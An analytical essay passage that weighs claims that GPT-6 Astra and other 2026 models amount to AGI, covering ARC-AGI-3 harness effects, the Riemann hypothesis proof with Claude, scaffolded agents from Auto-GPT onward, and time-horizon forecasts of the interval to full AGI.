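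However, discarding a model's working state may understate what it can do. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and sells them that way. The human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Bauschard (2026) goes further in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, arguing that people rely on notebooks, calculators and each other, so it isn't obvious why an AI should have to give up its tools to qualify as AGI.

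The adapter's score is the better estimate of what Astra can do. The launch rules were meant to exclude help designed for these games, but retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any developer can switch on. The rules also let a company run anything behind its API, so the official score would presumably have included both features if OpenAI had made them automatic instead of optional. Bauschard's argument about tools is weaker, because a harness that lets the model write its own maze-solver tests something the human testers weren't allowed to do.

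The Standard harness is still useful for ranking models, but it isn't neutral, because it penalises models with hidden reasoning more than models that write all their reasoning out. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems the right approach.

The choice of harness matters less to the comparison with people than the argument about it suggests. Even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, which was for easier games. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These results contradict the foundation's expectation before launch that AI might solve games but would need many more actions than people.

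### What Brockman and Huang claimed

According to Bauschard, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the start of the AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In Bauschard's account, Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. Both men run companies that benefit if customers believe them, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

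The claim is about an era, which makes it nearly impossible to test. If AGI means Google DeepMind's lowest level, Emerging AGI, the claim was already true three years ago. It is interesting only if AGI means something like competence at most of what people do, and a set of puzzle games is much too narrow to show that. ARC Prize says the same of its own benchmark, whose games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to The Next Web, Knoop wrote separately that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

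The foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4, which Bauschard expects to focus on invention. Critics could object that it makes a new test whenever AI passes the old one, but passing one test of efficient learning was never enough to meet its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can learn. Passing ARC-AGI-3 still removes one objection to the claim that AGI has arrived, because failing it would have been good evidence against that claim.

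The AGI Society, which is associated with an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found that no test is generally accepted and many have never been tried on Astra. Its table cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test, for instance, and for the Lovelace test, in which a program has to create something that its designers can't explain. Other tests require a robot, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

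The results that do exist are uneven. These come from OpenAI's own launch tables:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer; partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
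| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

The index in the bottom row combines several tests, and on it Astra barely improved on Sol, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was an eighth as high. A model that had become competent at nearly everything should presumably have gained more than 0.3 points. These tables don't include human scores, so 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't prove that Astra is worse than people at professional work. But anyone who claims that it meets OpenAI's charter has to show that it is better than people at most such work, and the tables don't show that either. (Even these figures moved around. The Next Web relays a finding by *Fortune* that OpenAI changed five published metrics after launch, including some of its competitors' scores.)

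When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of AI companies, replied to Huang, he pointed to ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As AGI Society explains, they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks come from a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They include:

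- following the plot of a new film
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- converting written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check
- producing Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help

This is a fairer test of generality than any single benchmark, because the tasks have so little in common. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence on the video game task, though real video games are far richer than a 64 by 64 grid. OpenAI has also used Astra to put at least one major result into checkable form, which is some evidence on the proofs. Astra may well be able to do several of the other tasks, but Huang's claim would require eight, and OpenAI's launch tables contain nothing about books, films or legal briefs. One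 weakness of the test is that prize-level tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, are beyond almost every human, so a system could fail all of them and still do everything a typical person can do.

Bauschard calls Astra "Proto-AGI". He thinks it may mark the beginning of an AGI era, but that the evidence doesn't yet show human-level ability across ordinary life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most valuable work. "Proto-AGI" has no agreed test, so his verdict can't be tested precisely, but it describes the evidence better than Huang's.

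### Missing scaffolding or missing skills

The argument that AGI is here and lacks only scaffolding goes back at least to February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 had just come out. *AGI is Here*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes four criteria for AGI: it should be able to think, plan and achieve goals, and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The essay argues that the new models clearly met the first three. They couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but it attributes this to their harnesses rather than to the models themselves, and says a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would fix it. It calls the result "minimum viable AGI".

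Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, looked at the same generation of models and answered no. By the most prominent definitions, he argues, they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others. His examples include:

- organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or anything else that takes more than a couple of days
- finding their way around websites
- running a vending machine when somebody is trying to scam them
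- learning from more than about a week of experience

He has two replies to people who blame the scaffolding. First, some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. Second, even if only scaffolding were missing, building the right scaffolding is a big part of the problem, so we don't have AGI until someone has built it.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support the essay more than Todd might have expected. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it was given a harness that let it search its own history, so the original harness had caused the failure. One of Todd's examples, that the best models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game, is also out of date. OpenAI says that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* in a harness that showed it only the screen.

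But Opus 4.6 scored 0% on another game with the same harness, and replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the harness doesn't explain all of those failures. The sandwich is also a poor example for the essay's case, because nobody had shown that the models of February could control a robot's hands well enough, and most of the difficulty lies in what the essay calls "some advances in robotics".

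Readers of *AGI is Here* raised a more serious problem. One pointed out that the author mostly used the models for coding, and that they were much less competent at other work. Another argued that long tasks and continual learning were the main gaps, and that summaries and retrieval only partly fill them. A third thought that models which update their own notes and work in groups might already have a weak form of continual learning. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. It writes that in Codex, Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones, so that less gets lost in compaction. This should help with long jobs, but it remains unclear whether such an agent can learn a trade as a new employee does, and a game that people finish in minutes can't test that.

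Todd's second reply is right about what exists at a given moment, because nobody can use a system whose scaffold hasn't been written. But it is a poor guide to how long that system will take to arrive. For ARC-AGI-3, the missing pieces turned out to be two settings that OpenAI already used in its products.

### What one model did and what people and models did together

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's own account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) credited a "team of mathematicians and machines" and noted that their work built on decades of research, including recent progress by Levent Alpöge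 of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

The most striking result since then also came from Alpöge, who on 20 November 2026 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Alpöge didn't publish an ordinary written version; a machine-generated draft of one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

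Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, expresses full confidence that the proof is correct. Volunteers made four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
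3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check matters because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis. The fourth used several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

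The proof is almost certainly correct, but it is harder to say who found it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's account. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote in his note that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But he says he isn't yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". The Lean check doesn't show how to divide the credit, and the only first-hand account is from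 Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude.

It helps to set out who or what produced each of the results that people cite:

| Result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Astra, keeping only its visible notes |
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Astra with OpenAI's context management |
| 99.95% on 25 games, as reported by Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 with a log, files and its own scripts |
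| Proposed Navier–Stokes solution | A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model and a team of mathematicians, with Astra formalising and checking the proof |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude, over about six weeks |

Only the first two rows are evidence about Astra on its own or with its maker's standard software. "General" in AGI describes the range of one system, which is why Metaculus requires a single unified system. Pooling the achievements of several companies' models and some of the world's best mathematicians makes the range look much wider than any one model has shown.

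Todd listed novel research among the things AI did worse than human experts, but the Riemann proof makes that look out of date in mathematics. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach", which also looks too confident now. A strict judge might nevertheless not count the proof towards the Marcus-Brundage tasks, because they require discoveries with little or no human involvement, and Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof with a less gifted partner or on its own.

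Mathematics may also be the most favourable field for this kind of success. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and exact feedback on whether they are right. Lean provides that feedback, but most jobs and much of science don't. This fits METR's finding, from the same month as the Riemann proof, that models are still weaker at work that needs judgment.

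## Whether scaffolded agents are a separate stage

The idea that a scaffold could turn a language model into an early AGI became popular in spring 2023, when two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, let people try it. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March, and within weeks it ranked first there. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima had wanted to automate an entire company and that a friend named the program.

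Both programs ran GPT-4 in a loop, roughly like this:

1. The user types in a goal, such as researching the market for a new product.
2. The program prompts GPT-4 to divide the goal into tasks and put them in order.
3. It prompts GPT-4 to do the first task. Auto-GPT could also search the web and use other software.
4. It saves the result in a database, so that it can later find text related to the current task and paste it into the prompt.
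5. It prompts GPT-4 to judge whether the task is finished, add any new tasks and reorder the list. Then it returns to step 3.

(BabyAGI's first version only wrote about each task and didn't act on it, but other developers soon made versions that could use the internet.)

Expectations for these agents were high. Kahn suggested that BabyAGI could run a content marketing business, and VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race* reported that agents had sped up an already fast race in generative AI. Someone also gave a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called it ChaosGPT.

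Little came of this. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he then conceded that some people found it useful for market research. It strayed from its task, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs and couldn't find a practical job that either did well. One commenter on Seth Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) found that they wandered off the subject even when writing blog posts from a list. The commenter realised that the same model had seemed much more coherent in ordinary chats largely because a person was constantly correcting it.

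### Agents as a new kind of system

Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, thought that programs like these might "fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". He set out the full argument in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). When you use a chatbot, you bring the goal, write a prompt, judge the answer and try something else if it isn't good enough. Psychologists call this kind of self-direction executive function. A scaffold can automate it by prompting the model to set subgoals and check its own progress.

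The scaffold can also supply episodic memory, the ability to recall particular past events. Herd expects memory and self-direction to make each other more useful. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush. A plain search of its records might return anything to do with shopping. If the scaffold first prompts the model to identify what went wrong, it can search for that specific problem. If the problem was the order form, the search can find earlier orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush at all, the search can find cases where a shop used another name for a product. Improving one component therefore makes the others more valuable, and individuals can contribute because writing a scaffold takes little computing power.

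*Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference page that Herd edited, likewise describes the added components as filling gaps in the model's abilities. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, calls the language agent a new kind of AI architecture. But a new architecture isn't necessarily a stage on the way to AGI. Forecasting with such a stage requires a threshold for how capable an agent must be before the stage begins, and these descriptions don't give one.

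Herd also predicted an internet full of bots "thinking" and doing things within a year. When he reviewed the post around the end of 2024, he wrote that progress had been slower than he expected, and gave three reasons:

- Models were worse at reasoning step by step than he had assumed. People rarely write down every step of their thinking, so ordinary training text has too few examples, and developers had to train models such as o1 specially.
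- Agents had trouble reading web pages until they could look at images of them.
- Developers were keener on building better models than better agents.

The first two are mostly weaknesses of the model, so his explanation gives the model a much larger role than his original argument did. He still expected agents to be the first transformative AGIs. He also made his own undated two-stage forecast, in which "subhuman AGI" comes soon and the move from there to dangerous superhuman systems is relatively slow.

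### A capable model with a simple wrapper

The same failures made another commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* less worried about GPT-4. The commenter argued that if the model could really understand its situation and act on it, a crude self-prompting loop should be enough to show it, and that a slightly better loop would never turn a model that fell short into transformative AI. On this view, if a new model accomplishes little with the first simple wrapper, people can probably relax about that model.

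This sceptic thought that a model's real thinking happens inside the network as it produces each token, and that the written monologue of an agent like Auto-GPT is a much weaker process. The sceptic also thought that a generally intelligent model would notice and use the opportunity that even a clumsy agent loop gave it, but allowed for the embarrassing possibility that somebody adds a phrase as silly as "let's think step by step" and Auto-GPT suddenly becomes much more capable.

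A third commenter, who used ChatGPT to run games of *Dungeons & Dragons*, found that the details of the wrapper mattered a lot. With no wrapper, the model eventually forgot earlier events. Starting a new conversation with a summary of the old one worked much better, but lost detail. The game ran more smoothly still when a second copy of the model trimmed the conversation after every turn. This is only one person's experience with a game, but it shows how a wrapper can help a model that is plainly not an AGI.

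The sceptic promised a longer explanation, which seems to be *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). That essay argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, and compares it with Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough time and memory. In its example, a model reads "vulpnftj = -1", is asked for 3 + vulpnftj and answers 2. The model has presumably never seen that variable, but it has learned a pattern with a blank for a variable's name. The essay suggests that language models do everything with such patterns, which can be very abstract, and can't create new ones while they run.

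If that is right, any proto-AGI is either an ordinary system with many patterns or already an AGI. The essay does allow for a short period in which a general core exists but has little computing power and little control over the system's behaviour. From the outside, this system would look almost the same as one without the core, so nobody could tell when the interval to full AGI had begun.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that even very simple systems are Turing-complete. If the threshold for general intelligence is equally low, AI may have crossed it decades ago, and all the differences that matter to us lie above it. The reply is strong because the analogy supports a low threshold at least as well as it supports a sudden jump near human level.

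### Agency as a separate dimension

Mowshowitz imagines a future GPT that is superhuman at a wide range of tasks but has no goals. You could ask it how to build safe fusion power plants, and it would give its best answer. Auto-GPT was nearly the opposite, since it pursued a goal by itself, but badly. If ability and agency are separate dimensions, running a model in a loop gives it more agency without necessarily making it more able. Google DeepMind's separate scale for autonomy is consistent with this view, whereas OpenAI's five stages treat agents as one stage in a single sequence.

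Mowshowitz regards a lack of goals as a severe limit on what a model can accomplish. He worries about what he calls an "agent overhang", in which models become very capable while nobody turns them into agents, so that the first good wrapper produces a very capable agent all at once. He therefore thought it was better for people to build weak agents early, so that agents would improve gradually and give some warning. Early agents make a long interval between proto-AGI and full AGI more likely, while a large overhang could reduce it to the time it takes to write some software.

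*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejects the separation, arguing that a general intelligence without goals makes no sense because every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome. GPT-4 could answer difficult questions but couldn't stay on the subject through a series of blog posts. That looks like ability without agency, but anyone who accepts the essay's argument can reply that answering those questions never required general intelligence.

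Part of the disagreement is about the word "agency", which can mean freedom to act without approval, having a goal, or being good at pursuing a goal over many steps. A programmer can give an agent freedom by deleting the line that asks the user for approval, and can give it a goal by typing one into the prompt, but neither makes the model more capable. The third is an ability, and METR's time horizons partly measure it. Training seems to have improved it more than wrappers have, although Mowshowitz expected it to come from years of tinkering with wrappers.

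### Scaffolds as a cover for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that rely on an AI's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. For example, a long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. They think these workarounds make a system look more general than it is, so they prefer many narrow tests to broad tasks that a system might solve through "compensatory strategies".

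Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests include learning a procedure and later carrying it out when given only its name, as well as remembering a person's preferences and following them without a reminder. For example, an assistant told to avoid exclamation marks in letters to one client should still avoid them a month later. A scaffold can imitate this by storing the instruction and pasting it into every relevant prompt. That works well for one rule, but less well for the thousands of small things people learn on the job.

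Thane Ruthenis goes much further in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He argues that language models solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, plus close variations on them, whereas real agency means staying on target even when a task has become very different from anything memorised. In his view, newer models can fool people for longer because they have memorised more templates. He expects current scaling methods to mask this problem more and more without fixing it, and thinks increasingly contrived scaffolds have brought almost no improvement. He takes the need for so much help as evidence that the models have no seed of generality. If they had one, he writes, "the most naïve AutoGPT setup" of early 2023 would have brought it out.

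Herd's sceptic makes the same argument, so the two don't count as independent support for each other. The inference is also weak, because a poor scaffold can hide a real ability, as GPT-4's roughly tenfold improvement on SWE-bench Lite with a later scaffold suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues' position is easier to defend, since they credit models with the abilities they have and claim only that some important ones are missing.

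### What the views predict, and what happened

The authors don't state all of these predictions themselves, but they follow fairly naturally from each view:

| View | Simple scaffold, strong model | Elaborate scaffold, weak model | Learning over weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds add new abilities | Much of the model's potential goes unused | Large gains on many kinds of task | Improves as the memory system improves |
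| A simple wrapper is enough | Works if the model is capable enough | Fails, however clever the scaffold | Depends on the model |
| Agency is a separate dimension | Very able, but with only as much freedom as people allow | Acts freely but badly | No particular prediction |
| Scaffolds hide missing abilities | Does well until the task gets long or unfamiliar | Looks better on the tasks its designers had in mind | Fails until the model itself can keep learning |

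Simple scaffolds on strong models have worked far better than Herd's argument would suggest. Most of the open-source coding agents that Rombaut examined run a plain loop, simpler than Auto-GPT's, which had a ranked task list and a searchable memory. These agents still do much more useful work than Auto-GPT did, and the biggest change has been the model.

But the exact scaffold matters more than the sceptic thought. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a scaffold that kept its private reasoning and summarised old text. A strong model seems to need a scaffold that doesn't hinder it, which is a much lower requirement than an artificial version of the brain's executive system.

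The sceptic also proposed a test, which was that if larger models of the same type kept failing in the same way when placed in a loop, the whole design was probably incapable of becoming AGI. Larger models haven't kept failing that way. By early 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Developers have changed how they train the models since 2023, so a determined sceptic could say they are no longer the same type. Even so, Auto-GPT's failure turned out to be poor evidence about language-model agents in general.

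Elaborate scaffolds can make weak models do surprisingly well, but mainly on tasks that somebody already understood. About half of the scaffolds that Qian and colleagues tested on GPT-5.4-mini contained code that solved some of the questions directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, did worse on GAIA when it had to write a full plan and then follow it. Nobody has shown that a scaffold can give a weak model broad competence, so on this point the evidence favours the view that scaffolds hide missing abilities.

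Ruthenis deserves credit for making several claims that people can check:

| *A Bear Case*, March 2025 | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025, but might take years | The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Longer reasoning probably won't "solve" maths; if it does, the other predictions may fail too | Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
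| Reports of AI systems innovating on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | The Riemann proof has survived independent checks, but Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work |
| Reinforcement learning won't carry over well to work that is hard to verify | METR and Kirgis and colleagues both found that models were weak at work requiring judgment |
| Language models will be useful tools in the 2030s, but won't become AGI | Too early to tell |

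His prediction about reinforcement learning has held up well. One of the most famous problems in maths has been solved, though maths as a whole has not been "solved", and he warned that success in maths might undermine the rest of his case. His claim that agents can't stay on target in unfamiliar situations also looks too strong now that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished a *Pokémon* game and Astra has learned dozens of puzzle games without instructions. He expected to be nearly certain of his view by the end of 2025, but the evidence since then doesn't justify that much confidence.

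The presence of a scaffold is a poor way to define a stage. Auto-GPT had a goal, a planner, tools and a memory in April 2023, but it couldn't reliably write a series of blog posts. An agent in 2026 has similar parts and can do a day's programming. A forecaster who dates proto-AGI from the first system with these parts will put it years earlier than one who dates it from the first system that uses them well.

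### Training a model inside its scaffold

Developers have also made model and scaffold harder to separate by running models inside a scaffold during reinforcement learning. The model's parameters then adapt to that scaffold's tools, output format and way of shortening old text. GPT-5.4 did 44 points better in OpenAI's Codex than in a research scaffold. Some of the difference came from faults in the research scaffold, and some may have come from this kind of training.

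Swapping scaffolds on a finished model can't separate these causes. A developer could instead train two copies of one model, each in a different scaffold, and then test both copies in both scaffolds. If both copies did better in the same scaffold, that scaffold would be better. If each copy did best in the scaffold it had trained in, much of the gain would come from the match between model and scaffold. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models because they can't train them.

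Training has also given models some of the abilities that Herd thought a scaffold would have to add. He wrote that a language model couldn't pause, recognise that a decision was important and think about it in several ways before making it. Models such as o1 now do something very similar within a single answer, and the ability has mattered as much as he expected.

The engineer Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, responds to this mixing by treating the whole product as one thing. He calls modern models "proto-agentic" systems and says that the biggest jumps in performance often come from the scaffolding around the model. But his list of scaffolding includes "reinforcement signals" as well as tools and memory. If the list covers training, his claim is much more plausible, but we then learn little from it about what a programmer can add to a finished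 model. He also found the agents of 2025 mostly unimpressive and expected that running large numbers of models together would bring a dramatic change in 2026.

A company that trains its next model inside a scaffold produces the model and the agent at the same time, which weakens the case for forecasting a model stage followed by an agent stage. There may still be a delay while outsiders write better scaffolds, but it recurs within each generation of models.

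### People use notes too

If scaffolds hide the lack of some ability, the best candidate is lasting learning. One objection is that people also depend on notes and tools. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a similar point about human intelligence: some systems are too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people can often work them out with pen and paper, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an agent's use of notes should not count against it.

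The parallel works well for facts but less well for skill. A lawyer who looks up a statute is no worse a lawyer for it, and an agent that searches a file for a client's address does much the same. But after six weeks in a job, a new employee needs fewer notes than on the first day, notices problems sooner and has a better idea of what to look up. They couldn't write down everything that has changed. If people leave out most of their reasoning when they write, as in Herd's explanation for the slow progress of agents, notes will also leave out a lot of what a worker has learned.

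A scaffolded agent can also accumulate more experience than fits in its context window. For example, an agent that reads and writes a million tokens each working day gets through 30 million in six weeks. A context window of one million tokens can hold at most about 3% of that at once. The scaffold has to summarise the rest or search it for the right part, and a search only helps if something in the current task shows that an old event is relevant. An experienced person often makes that connection without looking for it.

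Notes can do more than store facts, though. Voyager's library of *Minecraft* programs gave it a limited way to acquire skills. Developers can also retrain a model on records of its own work. An agent that took notes during the day and had its parameters updated every night might learn a job quite well, even if it learned nothing permanent during any one conversation. It isn't clear whether Hendrycks and colleagues would count the nightly update as part of the system or as outside help. The distinction wouldn't matter to an employer as long as the agent got better at the job.

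A direct test would be to give agents and new employees the same unfamiliar job for six weeks, let both keep notes, and set them fresh tasks at the end of each week. How quickly each group improved would matter more than its first score. Removing the notes at the end would show how much each group relied on them.

The evidence so far doesn't come close to this. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days, and METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is based on tasks that take a person at most 30 hours. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, but Alpöge was there throughout and could remember what they had tried.

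## Forecasts of the time between the two stages

In December 2025, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and, as The Decoder reports, expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his estimate would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

Unusually, Legg forecast the interval itself, so readers don't have to calculate it from two separate medians. He also defined both thresholds. But other people can't check his reasoning. It is unclear whether three to six years is his 50% range or his 90% range, and whether he expects a shorter interval if minimal AGI comes late.

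### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizons provide a trend that anyone can extrapolate. A forecaster could put the early stage at a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and the late stage at one working year (2,000 hours). The time to reach either is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings, and a working year is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they have recently, they would reach a working month in 14 months and a working year in 28. At the pre-2024 pace of one doubling every seven months, they would take 24 and 49 months.

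A stricter success rate makes the present horizon shorter. Naam gives the same model an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is two doublings lower:

| Success rate | Doubling time | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 14 | 28 | 14 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 24 | 49 | 25 months |
| 80% | 4 months | 22 | 36 | 14 months |
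| 80% | 7 months | 38 | 63 | 25 months |

Counting from May 2026, a one-year horizon could come between September 2028 and August 2031. 80,000 Hours starts from an 80% horizon of three hours in September 2026 and gets a similar answer, with month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later.

Requiring the stricter success rate for both stages delays them equally, so the interval stays the same. The interval is longer if only the late stage requires the stricter rate. If the early stage requires 50% success on month-long tasks and the late stage requires 80% success on year-long tasks, the interval is 22 months at the faster pace and 39 months at the slower pace.

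The table also assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, but they don't always. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a record 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

The doubling time also need not stay constant. A model that can do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills that year-long tasks require, in which case the later doublings would be faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the interval from a month to a year shrinks from 14 months to about nine. At that rate, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite by then. Forecasters who agree on every measurement so far can therefore make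 very different predictions for 2029.

A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks might still fall short of full AGI, because the tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software. 80,000 Hours expects that a model capable of year-long coding tasks could probably do messier office work lasting several days or weeks, which it calls close to AGI but not quite there. It gives the example of a software engineer who spends half her time coding and the rest working out what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, she finishes her work only about 1.8 times as fast.

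Naam's data from inside two companies suggests that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large. At 80% success, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the models' benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay both stages by 20 months without changing the interval. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would also make the interval on real work longer than the table shows.

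### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. In other models, AI takes over some of the research, so better AI arrives sooner.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, who also led that year's review of gains made after training, built an influential model of this kind. His interval starts when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. The model takes an estimate of how much more effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI would need to get from the first point to the second. It then calculates how quickly higher spending, better chips and better algorithms would supply that increase, with AI doing a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

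For example, suppose that the AI that can do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, so the increase would take 3.7 years, or a little under two if help from AI doubled the pace throughout. Davidson's median was about three years. The weakest input is the size of the compute gap, which nobody has measured. The starting point is also hard to observe, because no benchmark measures the share of the world's cognitive work that an AI could do.

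The AI Futures Project uses milestones that are closer to what happens inside an AI company. The Automated Coder is followed by the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research as a whole. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, which makes it similar to Legg's full AGI. Superintelligence is the last milestone.

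In its update of August 2026, AI Futures Project explains a simple way to date the first milestone. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

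Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Present uplift is only 1.2 | 33 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |

The uplift needed for the Automated Coder hardly matters, but the other two inputs matter a lot and are much harder to measure than a time horizon. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, though METR thought its results were biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The evidence on doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic staff, in which the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which taken literally is a doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is an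 average from a later survey about a different model.

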